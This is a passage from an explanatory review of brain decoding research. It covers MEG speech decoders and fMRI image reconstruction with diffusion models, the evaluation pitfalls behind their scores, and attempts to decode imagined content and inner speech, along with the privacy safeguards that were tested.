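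Even so, much of the accuracy comes from the language model's prior. The model's prompt described a patient making a short request to hospital staff. With a generic prompt, the word error rate rose from 36.6% to 55.2%. On a broader set of 100 sentences, which included questions and small talk, the error rate was 44.8%.

Jayalath and Parker Jones compare their result with the 2021 implant study, which had a median word error rate of 25.6% with a 50-word vocabulary. But the person in that study was trying to speak, while their volunteer was listening. SimpleB2T also needs to know when each word began and how many words the sentence contains. Someone using it to communicate would have to produce each word five times, and on these figures only about a quarter of the sentences would be fully correct. The repair gives much better evidence that MEG contains information about individual heard words,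 but the system is still far from usable as a device for talking.

### Finding out where a score comes from

Timing can affect a test in ways other than overlapping windows. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate three possible sources of a decoder's score: clues in how researchers prepare the data, the brain's response to a short stretch of speech, and context from the rest of the sentence.

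They began with a decoder that received MEG recordings for whole sentences of different lengths and ranked the possible next words or word fragments. Its first choice was right 90.6% of the time. When noise of the same length replaced the recordings, its first choice was still right 66.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing. Software pads short recordings to match longer ones, so a network can use the padding to estimate a sentence's length, which helps identify the sentence. When every input had the same length, accuracy fell to 5.1% with MEG and 1.5% with noise.

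To measure the brain's contribution, the researchers switched to Défossez and colleagues' task of matching three seconds of MEG to the right sound clip in a list. All the MEG segments were the same length, each was decoded separately, and none of the speech had appeared in training. The right clip ranked first 44% of the time among 1,464 candidates in an English dataset, and 22% of the time among 825 in a Dutch one. Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time in both.

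These scores show that MEG recordings contain plenty of information about the speech a person hears. They can't be compared directly with the 66.3% for noise, which comes from the next-word task. As in Défossez and colleagues' test, a decoder could match clips by their rhythm without recovering any words.

In most of the remaining errors, 95.7% in the English dataset, the decoder chose a clip from the wrong sentence. The researchers therefore pooled the evidence from all the windows in the same sentence, which raised the scores to 52% and 29%. They had to tell the software which windows belonged together. The gain shrank to zero as they mixed in more unrelated MEG, so pooling strengthened evidence already in the recordings. With EEG, where the decoder identified fewer than 1% of clips, pooling didn't help.

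Adding context also let sentence length affect the score in another way. Long sentences have more clips on the list, so they tend to collect more support. The score was 52% with a correction for this and 71% without it. A researcher who hadn't checked for the effect of length could easily have reported the higher figure as a breakthrough.

Scores for meaning, such as BERTScore, need a similar check. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that a decoder that always answers "the the" gets a BERTScore of 0.87, higher than the roughly 0.84 reported for text decoded from MEG, even though its word error rate is 95%. Always answering "I don't know" scored 0.80. These figures come from different texts, so they can't be used to rank the decoders, but they show that a BERTScore means little without a baseline.

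### Controls for a credible result

Yang and colleagues treat credibility as a separate criterion for judging decoders, alongside accuracy, robustness and efficiency. They caution that a missing control is not evidence that a decoder works or that it fails. Four controls would have exposed the problems described above.

- Noise input should keep everything about the recording except the brain activity, including its length and any overlaps. Noise cut to a standard length would have missed the clue that produced the 66.3%. Jayalath and Parker Jones used a signal with recognisable pulses because plain noise gives a network little to line up between windows.
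- The language model should also run alone, with the same prompt, vocabulary and sentence length as the full decoder. In the SimpleB2T test it got about a quarter of the words right without any brain data, and the recording deserves no credit for those.
- The test should use unseen stimuli. The sentences must be absent from training altogether, including from other people's recordings and from earlier repetitions by the same person. Nor should the software supply correct words during the test.
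- The recording should be cut into fixed windows, so that their length reveals nothing about the words. Fixed length isn't enough if the decoder can compare overlapping windows: d'Ascoli and colleagues' windows all lasted exactly three seconds. When the software knows where each word begins, decoding the windows separately closes that gap.

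## How are seen images reconstructed, and how faithful are the pictures?

*Brain-IT* (Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that turns an fMRI scan of someone looking at a photograph into a realistic picture. The picture usually shows the right kind of object in roughly the right place. For one volunteer, software compared each picture with 1,000 photographs and ranked the original first 39% of the time, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing. The scans evidently supply a lot of information, but most of the pictures were not close enough to the original for the software to identify it.

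Picture decoders use image generators that draw a convincing photograph whatever the scan contains, a weakness they share with the text decoders that did as well on noise as on EEG. In all the experiments below, cooperative volunteers looked at real pictures in a scanner. Imagined pictures are harder to study because, as Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out in *Seeing Without Seeing*, nobody can observe the true image to check the result.

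### From film clips to diffusion models

In 2011 Nishimoto and colleagues scanned people watching film clips. They fitted an encoding model that predicted each voxel's response to the edges and movement in a clip, then searched a large library for clips whose predicted responses matched the scan. Shirakawa and colleagues regard this as retrieval, not reconstruction in the current sense. They also found that many frames in the test films were almost identical to frames in the training films.

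Shen and colleagues made new pictures instead of choosing existing ones. Their 2019 method relies on VGG19, a neural network that recognises objects. The network's early layers respond to edges and colours at particular places in a picture, and its later layers respond to more complex shapes. The decoder predicts these responses from the scan, and a program then adjusts a picture x until VGG19 responds to it in the predicted way. It looks for the x that minimises

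Σₗ ‖φₗ(x) − ŷₗ‖²

where φₗ(x) is the response of layer l to the picture and ŷₗ is the response predicted from the brain. Shen and colleagues trained the decoder on only 1,200 photographs, yet it could also reconstruct simple artificial shapes, which were nothing like the training photographs.

The pictures became far more realistic in 2023, when Takagi and Nishimoto connected fMRI to Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They used linear regression to predict from each scan a compressed version of the picture, which gave a rough layout, and the CLIP embedding of its captions. Brain-Diffuser and MindEye followed in the same year, and MindEye2 in 2024.

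### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns by repairing pictures that its designers have deliberately spoiled. Training takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε

As t increases, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows, until nothing but noise is left. A neural network receives the spoiled picture, the value of t and a description c, such as a CLIP embedding. It has to work out what noise was added, so training minimises

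‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step, typically over about 50 steps. The early steps settle the overall layout and the later ones fill in the detail. The description steers every step. If it is vague or wrong, the network still moves towards something that looks like its training pictures, so the result is usually realistic. Starting from different noise gives a different picture, which means that researchers can generate several from the same scan and choose among them.

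The description can be very detailed. Iyer, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI*, explain that MindEye2 uses a version of CLIP with 256 embeddings for each picture, each containing 1,664 numbers, or about 426,000 numbers in total. MindEye2 first uses linear regression to convert a person's voxels into a format shared between people, and then a neural network predicts the CLIP numbers. An image generator can turn these numbers into a picture. Alternatively, the software can compare them with the embeddings of candidate photographs and pick the closest, which is called identification and doesn't require generating an image.

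Most of these systems learn from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains scans of eight people who each spent 30 to 40 hours in an unusually powerful 7-tesla scanner. Each person saw up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes, for three seconds at a time. All eight saw 1,000 of the same photographs, which researchers normally keep for testing. They also average the scans from repeated viewings of each test photograph, so the standard scores don't measure how well a decoder works from a single viewing.

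### How Brain-IT joins layout and meaning

*Brain-IT*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, describes a decoder that starts with about 40,000 voxels per person, mainly in visual areas. An encoding model has already learned a list of numbers for each voxel, describing what the voxel responds to. The decoder uses these lists to sort the voxels into 128 clusters that are the same for everyone. One cluster might hold voxels that respond to edges in the upper left of the picture, and another voxels that respond to animals. The voxels in a cluster can come from different places in different people's brains.

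The software combines the activity of the voxels in each cluster into a list of 512 numbers. A transformer then exchanges information between the 128 lists and predicts features for separate parts of the picture. Earlier systems usually compressed the whole scan into a single summary first, and Beliy and colleagues think this step lost information about where things were in the picture.

The predictions feed two branches:

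- The layout branch predicts the responses of a VGG network and adjusts a picture until its responses match, much as Shen and colleagues did. This gives a coarse image with the main shapes and colours.
- The meaning branch predicts the 256 CLIP embeddings. After a first round of training, it trains together with the diffusion model, so the two can settle on a description that suits brain data better than CLIP's own.

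To join the branches, the software adds moderate noise to the coarse image and passes it to the diffusion model. The model therefore starts from a rough layout instead of pure noise, and the meaning branch guides the rest of the process.

The diffusion model makes the picture easier to recognise but less accurate pixel by pixel. The average pixel correlation with the original falls from 0.44 for the coarse image alone to 0.39 for the final picture, while the score for pairwise identification, measured with CLIP, rises from 86% to 96%. Some loss of pixel accuracy is expected, because a sharp edge in slightly the wrong place lowers the correlation more than a blurred one.

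A second diffusion model then smooths textures and corrects details such as a cat's eyes. These changes probably come much more from what the model has learned about cats than from the scan, and a viewer can't tell which details came from the scan.

### Forty hours, one hour and fifteen minutes

The table compares Brain-IT with its predecessors. Structural similarity measures how well local patterns of light and dark match. Random guessing would score 50% on pairwise identification.

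| Decoder | Data from the person | Pixel correlation | Structural similarity | Pairwise identification (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye | 40 hours | 0.319 | 0.360 | 93.3% |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 0.431 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 0.386 | 0.486 | 96.4% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 0.419 | 79.2% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 0.331 | 0.473 | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT, one person only | 1 hour | 0.396 | 0.484 | 94.7% |
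| Brain-IT, one person only | 15 minutes | 0.336 | 0.476 | 91.3% |

The first five rows are averages over four people. On these measures, Brain-IT with one hour of data does about as well as MindEye2 with 40 hours. The 15-minute result comes from one person, whose one-hour scores are above the four-person averages, so this person was easier than average to decode.

Brain-IT can be adapted to a new person with fifteen minutes of scanning, or 450 picture viewings. Only the numbers describing that person's voxels have to change, because the rest of the model has already learned from other people in the dataset. Beliy and colleagues also used an encoding model to predict people's brain responses to about 120,000 more photographs, and trained Brain-IT on those predictions as if they were scans. *The Pictorial Cortex* (2026) presents a model that doesn't need to be trained on the new person's recordings,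 although its pictures are generally slightly less accurate for people it hasn't been trained on.

Beliy and colleagues warn that the pairwise scores misleadingly make the problem look nearly solved. At 96.4%, a reconstruction resembles, on average, about 36 of the 999 other test photographs more than it resembles the right one. When the software has to pick the right photograph out of 1,000, Brain-IT succeeds 39% of the time and MindEye2 24%, both for the same person. This harder test shows a much clearer difference between the two decoders and a lot of room for improvement.

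Beliy and colleagues also show failures, some with the right content but the wrong layout, and others with the reverse. Someone who saw only the reconstruction could not tell whether it contained an error, or which kind.

### Reconstructing pictures within seconds

Researchers ran the analyses behind all of those results long after the scan. In July 2026 Iyer and colleagues reported a version of MindEye2 that works while the person is still in the scanner. Iyer, one of the developers, was the only participant. The scanner was a 3-tesla model, a type that tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have.

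The decoder had already been trained on data from seven people in NSD. The researchers adjusted it with about an hour of scans from Iyer and tested it in a later session. Iyer saw a photograph every four seconds, kept looking at a small red dot, and pressed a button to say whether it had appeared before. The decoder then tried to pick each photograph from a list of 50, using only scans from the first time Iyer saw it.

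The fastest mode waits about eight seconds after a photograph appears, so the blood response has time to peak. A slower mode waits about half a minute, and another waits until the end of a five-minute run. Waiting longer helps because the photographs follow one another so quickly that their blood responses overlap, and later scans help the software separate them.

| Analysis | Typical delay | Right photograph chosen from 50 | Pairwise identification of reconstructions (CLIP) |
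|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 14.5 seconds | 36% | 62.9% |
| Slow | 36 seconds | 58% | 63.7% |
| End of run | 2.7 minutes | 66% | 65.0% |
| Full analysis after the session | About a day | 76% | 72.1% |
| Full analysis, three viewings averaged | About a day | 90% | 75.4% |

Guessing would be right 2% of the time, so even the fast mode is far above chance. But 36% is only 18 correct answers out of 50 test photographs, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The team showed reconstructions during a live scan, but these figures come from replaying the recorded data under the same time limits.

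The last two columns show how much harder reconstruction is than identification. At the end of a run, the software could pick the right photograph two times in three from a set of 50. When the pictures it drew were tested against a single wrong alternative, they were the better match only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Iyer and colleagues say the pictures "clearly lack a high degree of fidelity" and warn against treating them as a view into someone's mind.

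They also replaced the large CLIP embedding with one of only 1,024 numbers and used a different image generator, expecting more natural pictures. The new pictures looked more natural and coherent but resembled the originals less. In the full analysis of single viewings, the share of photographs the software identified correctly fell from 76% to 10%, so a viewer who judged the two systems by how good their pictures looked would have chosen the worse decoder.

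### Convincing pictures from shuffled scans

The most serious criticism of diffusion-based reconstruction comes from Shirakawa and colleagues, who tested Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Brain-Diffuser. Both methods gave reasonable results on NSD. The researchers then tried them on Deeprecon, a dataset collected by Shen and colleagues. It has 1,200 training photographs, and its test set contains 50 photographs from categories absent from training and 40 artificial images, such as simple shapes.

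On the Deeprecon dataset, both methods still produced realistic pictures, but the pictures were much less like what the person had seen. Even for a plain geometric shape, the output looked like a photograph of something else. The older method by Shen and colleagues worked on both datasets.

Shirakawa and colleagues also found that Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures for each scan and published the one most similar to the photograph the person saw. This selection requires the original photograph, which nobody would have when decoding an unknown scan. It also explains why Shirakawa and colleagues could get convincing pictures from shuffled scans. Brain-Diffuser's developers did not select pictures this way.

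Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put the problem into a formula. The strength of the evidence from a convincing picture is

P(convincing | the decoder works) / P(convincing | the decoder doesn't work)

A convincing picture is weaker evidence that a decoder works if researchers chose it as the best of several. Suppose a picture generated from a meaningless recording is convincing one time in five, and a picture from a working decoder is convincing nine times in ten. A single convincing picture then multiplies the odds that the decoder works by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the researchers keep the best of five, the meaningless recording yields a convincing picture with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a working decoder almost always yields one, so the ratio falls to about 1.5. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that higher resolution can't strengthen the evidence, because processing after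 the scan, such as Brain-IT's polishing step, adds no information about what the person saw.

### Why the output stays close to the training pictures

Shirakawa and colleagues found that NSD's photographs fall into about 40 groups, which they could label with single words such as "giraffe", "tennis" or "airplane". The same groups occur in the training and test sets, and many test photographs have a similar subject and even a similar composition to a training photograph. A decoder can therefore do well by recognising the group and using the generator to produce a typical example.

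Output dimension collapse makes this more likely, because linear regression can only mix the embeddings of its training pictures. If all the training pictures showed giraffes or aeroplanes, the regression would convert a scan of someone looking at a teapot into some mixture of giraffe and aeroplane embeddings. The generator would turn that mixture into a realistic picture with no teapot in it.

To test whether collapse happens with real scans, the researchers removed one group of pictures at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and tested the decoder on that group. The predicted embeddings moved towards other groups. The decoder's accuracy at identifying the right group was often 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40. Yet its pairwise scores often stayed above chance, which is another reason to distrust those scores.

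Deeprecon has far fewer training photographs than NSD, but this is unlikely to fully explain the failures, because the comparison decoder in the skiing test had the same amount of training data and differed only in having seen pictures from the missing group. A shortage of data also causes collapse, however. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that a linear mapping trained on n pictures can't produce embeddings that vary in more than n independent directions. NSD offers about 9,000 distinct training pictures per person, while a MindEye2 embedding contains about 426,000 numbers.

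Otsuka and colleagues split the decoder's error into two parts:

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − y*‖² + ‖y* − y‖²

Here ŷ is the predicted embedding, y is the true one, and y* is the mixture of training embeddings closest to y. Better scans can reduce the first part, but not the second. Because y* depends only on the pictures, researchers can calculate the second part before scanning anyone. On Deeprecon, the second part grew as the team cut the training set from 1,200 photographs to 150, and the best possible reconstructions became visibly worse. The second part remained large even when the training and test categories overlapped.

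One remedy is to predict each feature from its own small set of voxels instead of from every voxel. This suits features that describe one part of a picture, because voxels in the visual cortex also tend to respond to one part of the view. In theory, this approach needs only about s log(d/s) training examples, where s is the number of relevant voxels and d is the total. With 50 relevant voxels out of 10,000, that is around 265 examples. This helps explain how Shen and colleagues' method could reconstruct unfamiliar shapes after learning from 1,200 photographs.

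Shirakawa and colleagues found another problem that better scans wouldn't fix. They gave the image generators a photograph's true embeddings, as if the decoding had been perfect. Takagi and Nishimoto's method and Brain-Diffuser still produced pictures with similar content that looked noticeably different from the photograph, whereas Shen and colleagues' method came close to it. The CLIP embeddings that the first two methods used don't specify a picture in enough detail.

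### How far newer decoders answer the criticism

Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the realistic pictures came mostly from classification combined with content the generator invented. *MEIcoder* (2025), which decodes pictures from recordings of neurons instead of fMRI, also reports that earlier methods with image generators tend to invent content when the pictures are new. But Shirakawa and colleagues did not include MindEye2 or Brain-IT in their main experiments or their shuffling test.

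The published scores allow a rough check of whether those two decoders do more than identify a photograph's broad subject. If the 1,000 test photographs fell evenly into 40 groups, a decoder that recognised only the group would have a pairwise score of almost 99%, higher than Brain-IT's, but would rank the right photograph first only 4% of the time. MindEye2 does so 24% of the time and Brain-IT 39%, so both must recover more than the broad subject. They might still be recognising only narrower types of scene, because a decoder that could do no more than sort the photographs perfectly into about 390 equal groups would also score 39%.

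Brain-IT's design may also reduce the collapse. It predicts features for separate parts of the picture, and the extra 120,000 photographs widen the range of embeddings it learns from. Its mapping is nonlinear, so it isn't strictly limited to mixtures of training embeddings. It may still fail to reconstruct unfamiliar things, however. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that nonlinear models may be even more prone to collapse, because they fit their training data more closely. The extra photographs also come from COCO, the public collection that supplied the NSD pictures, so they probably contain much the same kinds of scene.

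Brain-IT's predecessors and rivals mostly share this limitation. *Moving Beyond Diffusion* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with another kind of generator but uses the same 1,000 NSD test photographs. *Neurons++* (October 2026) also uses them, to keep its scores comparable with earlier ones. The real-time study had a new participant and a different scanner, but most of its photographs came from NSD. Iyer and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how closely test pictures resemble the training pictures. CLIP and the image generators may even have been trained on the test photographs, since COCO is freely available online.

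*Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (Feng, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering the criticism. Its decoder, NeuroAdapter, feeds brain activity straight into Stable Diffusion, without predicting a CLIP embedding first. Like Takagi and Nishimoto's decoder, it generates several pictures, but it uses an encoding model to choose among them. The model predicts the brain response to each picture, and the software keeps the one whose prediction best matches the actual scan. This selection is fair because it never uses the photograph the person saw.

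When Feng and colleagues hid the activity of higher visual areas from the decoder, the content of the pictures changed completely, but hiding the activity of early visual areas left the general subject intact. The scan therefore controls at least the subject of what the generator draws.

Feng and colleagues also tested NeuroAdapter on Deeprecon, and say that nobody had previously published scores for a diffusion-based decoder on that dataset. Some of the pictures matched the shape of a coin or the orientation of a musical instrument, although neither category was in the training data. Pictures decoded from scans of people viewing pink artificial shapes came out reddish. These results suggest that a diffusion-based decoder can recover some visual properties of unfamiliar things. But getting a shape's colour roughly right is much less than reconstructing the shape, and each Deeprecon test image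 was viewed at least 20 times, which makes decoding easier. Feng and colleagues also report that quality varied a great deal from one generated picture to the next.

Beliy and colleagues tested Brain-IT only on NSD. Researchers could check whether it can reconstruct something missing from its training data by training it without any skiing pictures, including any among the 120,000 extra photographs, and then scanning someone who is looking at a skier.

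## Can decoders recover what a person imagines, remembers or says silently?

Freedom of thought mainly concerns content that a person has not chosen to share. To reach that content, a decoder has to work on imagination, memory or inner speech. Other decoding experiments don't test this, because the experimenter already knows what story or photograph a person in a scanner is hearing or seeing, and a paralysed person who tries to speak wants others to hear the words. *The Autonomous Mind*, an article on the right to freedom of thought, reports some success in inferring silent words and the objects in people's dreams, but warns against overstating what neuroscience can do.

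Decoders can now recover part of what people imagine, remember or say silently when an experimenter has told those people what to think about. Researchers have recovered only fragments, such as numbers during silent counting, when people had no such instructions.

### Why imagined content is harder to decode

Imagining something reactivates some of the brain activity that seeing it would produce, but the signal is weaker and coarser. Zhang and colleagues conclude in their review of imagined pictures that the overlap with seeing is strong for meaning and weak for visual detail. A decoder designed to recover the gist therefore has a better chance of succeeding than one designed to recover an exact picture.

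Training data are also scarce. Each person in NSD, the dataset behind most picture decoders, viewed photographs in up to 30,000 trials. Its imagery extension has only 432 trials per person, and in some of those the person looks at a picture instead of imagining one. Researchers therefore usually train a decoder on what people see or hear and then apply it to what they imagine, which works only to the extent that the brain uses the same patterns for both.

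Nobody but the participant knows what the participant imagined, so researchers have to score the output against the cue, meaning the word or picture that told the person what to imagine. Zhang and colleagues put the resulting uncertainty into a formula:

|d(output, cue) − d(output, thought)| ≤ d(cue, thought)

Here d is the distance between two items. The measured error can differ from the true error by as much as the thought differs from the cue. Suppose someone is told to imagine a particular beach photograph but remembers it without the people. A decoder that correctly leaves the people out will get a lower score. Averaging more trials doesn't solve the problem, because someone who misremembers a picture may do so every time.

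Timing is uncertain too, and, as Yang and colleagues point out, researchers have to separate the thought from the cue that prompted it.

### A rehearsed story, told silently

The Texas decoder that paraphrases stories from fMRI scans was trained only on scans of people listening to stories. In *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) also tested it on stories that the same three participants told silently to themselves. Each participant twice imagined telling five one-minute passages from *Modern Love*, a collection of true stories about relationships. They had rehearsed beforehand, according to Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people’s thoughts using brain scans*, so the researchers knew roughly which words to expect and when.

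NIH reports that Tang and colleagues could tell from the decoder's output which of five stories a participant was imagining. Guessing would be right one time in five, and choosing one item from five takes only about 2.3 bits of information. They also used BERTScore to compare the decoded text with the original passage, and found that some stretches were more similar than expected by chance. The output also resembled transcripts they had recorded from each participant, a useful check because people may not have kept to the original wording.

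The decoded stories are much less impressive than these tests suggest. In one passage, the narrator checks the phone in case an estranged wife has called to say she is moving back, but she never has. In one participant's decoded version, a woman might come and say she misses the narrator, which is close, but then she is dead. In another's, the police arrive to talk. In a passage about driving around Manhattan to find a parking space, one version describes turning left and right and going round another corner, but inside a building. In a different participant's version, the narrator goes into labour.

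A reader with only these texts would learn almost nothing reliable about what the participants were thinking. Given a short list of possible stories, though, the reader could work out which one it was. This is the more worrying result for privacy, because an interrogator may have such a list.

Huth thinks the decoder reaches something deeper than language. The imagined stories support this view less strongly than the silent films do, because a person who silently recites a rehearsed text is still using words.

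### Describing a remembered video

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) trained a decoder without having participants read or listen to words. Six Japanese adults watched 2,180 short, silent video clips in an fMRI scanner, and each spent about 17 hours on the experiments in total. Online workers wrote 20 English captions for each clip. A language model converted the captions into embeddings, and Horikawa used linear regression to predict each clip's average embedding from activity across the whole brain.

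To turn a predicted embedding into a sentence, the software starts with a meaningless placeholder and improves it over 100 rounds. In each round it blanks out some words or inserts new blanks, and a second language model fills in the blanks. The software then keeps the candidate sentences whose embeddings correlate best with the one predicted from the scan. Unlike the Texas decoder, which builds its text from left to right, Horikawa's search can change any word at any stage.

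Horikawa tested recall with 72 clips that the decoder had not been trained on. Participants read a short description of a clip, closed their eyes and replayed the clip in their minds for at least ten seconds. They then watched it again and rated how accurate and vivid their memory had been.

Software compared each decoded description with captions for 100 clips, so guessing would be right 1% of the time. When participants were watching the clips, the software picked the right caption about 50% of the time for all six of them. When they recalled the clips, accuracy varied widely between participants, and the best reached nearly 40%. These figures come from averaging five scans of each clip, although Horikawa also obtained understandable descriptions from a single recall. As with the imagined stories, the score measures only whether a description was close enough to identify the right clip.

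The result did not depend on the brain's language areas. When Horikawa located these areas in each participant with separate scans and excluded them from the analysis, accuracy for watched clips stayed at almost 50% on average, and accuracy for recalled clips fell only slightly. Shuffling the words of the descriptions still made them match the watched clips less well, so the remaining activity carried some information about how things in the scene related to each other, not only which objects were present. The decoder did poorly when it used only the language areas.

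Horikawa's decoder produced descriptions in English, although none of the participants was a native speaker and one had only limited English. A decoder might therefore be able to describe a remembered scene that the person never put into words. But the video clips showed mostly ordinary events, and Horikawa concedes that the method may rely on what usually happens in videos. Nobody knows whether it would correctly describe an unusual event, such as a man biting a dog.

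The written cues are a more basic worry, because the blood response to reading them lasts into the recall period and the decoder could be picking that up. Horikawa also ran the decoder on the preparation period, when participants were reading the cue. Accuracy was lower than during recall for everyone and close to chance for most. It should have been high if the decoder relied mainly on the response to the text, so reading probably doesn't account for most of the result.

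### Imagined pictures

The main test for imagined pictures is NSD-Imagery, which Kneeland and colleagues released in 2025. The eight people from NSD learned to associate letters with six simple shapes, six complex scenes and six words for concepts, then returned to the scanner. According to Feng and colleagues, participants saw a letter and had to imagine the matching item vividly.

About 500 raters then judged pictures that several decoders had produced from these scans. They chose between a picture decoded from the right scans and one that the same software had made from other brain activity, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Both pictures came from the same image generator, so neither had an advantage in realism. Zhang and colleagues compiled the scores from two reports.

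| Decoder | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, seen | Scenes, imagined | Concepts, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% |
| MindEye | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% | 65.7% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% | 55.7% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% | 71.0% |
| Shen and colleagues' method | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% | 61.6% |

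MindEye2 did best on seen scenes but fell to chance on imagined shapes. The performance of MIRAGE, which uses linear regression to predict embeddings of both text and images, dropped much less. Better decoding of seen pictures therefore doesn't automatically mean better decoding of imagined ones, and simpler decoders have tended to transfer better.

These are pairwise scores, and the software had averaged several attempts to imagine the same item. MIRAGE's pictures did poorly on stricter measures. For shapes and scenes combined, their pixel correlation with the original was 0.22 for seen items and 0.10 for imagined ones, though the pictures of imagined items kept much of the gist.

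In an earlier study, Koide-Majima and colleagues reported that their reconstructions of imagined photographs resembled the right picture more than a wrong one 75.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% when they used Shen and colleagues' older method. But they scored each method with the similarity measure it was designed to maximise, so comparing the two figures can be misleading.

In every study Zhang and colleagues reviewed where researchers scored an imagined picture against an image, participants had seen and memorised that image beforehand. Five of the six NSD-Imagery scenes were photographs that participants had already viewed repeatedly. The concept words are closer to real imagination because participants made up their own pictures, but raters could then judge the output only against the word. There is therefore evidence that decoders can partly recover a memorised picture, but hardly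 any on whether they can recover the details of an invented one. *AVID* (2026), a new fMRI dataset, uses sounds to prompt visual imagery.

People with aphantasia can't voluntarily form mental pictures, but researchers could decode what they were trying to imagine from activity in early visual cortex, as accurately as for other people. A decoder trained on activity recorded during seeing worked for the comparison group but not for those with aphantasia. Brain activity can therefore be decodable even when a person experiences no mental picture, which complicates any claim that a decoder shows what is in someone's mind.

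EEG and MEG are far behind. Zhang and colleagues found that these methods can sometimes distinguish categories of imagined things, but they found no study that had scored a reconstructed picture against an image. In the one EEG study that tried to produce pictures, participants saw the target just before imagining it, and a classifier recognised the pictures only slightly more often than the 2.5% expected by chance.

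### Inner speech recorded by implants

Implants in motor cortex come much closer to recovering exact words. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) studied four people. T12 and T15, whose speech implants were described earlier, have ALS. T16 could no longer speak clearly after a stroke, and T17, who also has ALS, can move only his eyes.

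The researchers first used a simple classifier to identify seven short words from half a second of brain activity. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For T12, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak and 72.6% when she imagined the mouth movements without attempting them. The overlap between attempted, inner and heard speech described earlier comes from these recordings, and it extended to silent reading. For T16, the classifier did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say aloud (80.0%), so an electrode in speech motor cortex can pick up words that the person never meant to produce.

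Three participants then said whole sentences silently while a decoder turned them into text in real time. The researchers supplied the sentences and trained the decoder on up to an hour of inner speech, together with earlier recordings of attempted speech.

| Participant | Word error rate, 50-word vocabulary |
|---|---|
| T12 | 24% |
| T15 | 14% |
| T16 | 33% |

In tests with T15 and T16 using a 125,000-word vocabulary, error rates ranged from 26% to 54%. The error rate for T15's attempted speech had been 2.5% with the same vocabulary. These figures for inner speech are rough because each test used only 15 to 29 sentences. Still, decoding about half to three-quarters of the words correctly from such a large vocabulary is strong evidence that motor cortex carries the wording of deliberate inner speech. The participants preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort.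 T15 eventually chose to imagine both the mouth movements and the voice of a well-known actor.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recovered inner speech better than chance in all three people. An implant meant for talking could therefore pick up words that its user wanted to keep private. Kunz and colleagues note that participant T15's existing system seldom produced unintended output, so this may be rare in practice.

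### Two ways to keep inner speech private

Both safeguards that Kunz and colleagues tested are changes to the decoder's software. The first makes use of a difference between trying to speak and speaking silently. Besides the pattern for each word, attempted speech shifts the average activity of the recorded neurons in a consistent direction:

v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

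Each c is the average activity over all the words in one condition, and v is the dimension the researchers call "motor-intent". They mixed attempted-speech and inner-speech trials at random, so slow drift in the electrodes couldn't have produced the difference. When they removed the part of the signal along v, a classifier could still tell the words apart but more often confused attempted speech with inner speech. The difference was present even in T17, whose attempts to speak produce no movement.

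The researchers then trained a decoder on both attempted and inner speech, labelling every inner-speech sentence as silence. It decoded attempted speech as well as before and gave almost no output for inner speech. They ran this test on stored recordings, so the result still needs confirmation in live use.

The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The decoder stays locked until the user silently says the password "chitty chitty bang bang", which the researchers chose because its sequence of sounds is unusual and people rarely say it. T12 silently said 40 sentences with the password and the same 40 without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials.

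That is a good first result from one person, but it is weak evidence of how often the system would unlock by accident over a whole day. Even if none of the 40 sentences without the password had unlocked it, the true rate of false unlocking could be as high as 7%. The researchers had also set the language model to give the password a 50% probability, matching its frequency in the test, but most inner speech in daily life would not contain it.

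Both methods prevent the device from printing inner speech by mistake, but the electrodes still record it, and someone with access to the stored recordings could train a different decoder on them.

### Thoughts that nobody cued

In all the results above, the experimenter chose the content. Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. T12 saw a sequence of three arrows, waited, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her how to remember the sequence. A classifier could identify each of the three directions better than chance from activity in her speech motor cortex during the wait, presumably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up".

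The researchers tested that explanation in several ways. The classifier failed when there was a single arrow, which doesn't require that strategy, although the hand movement was the same. It also failed when T12 had to remember the directions as a line drawing. It did better when they told her to remember the arrows in words than when they told her to picture them. T16 showed a similar but weaker effect, and only once the movement had begun.

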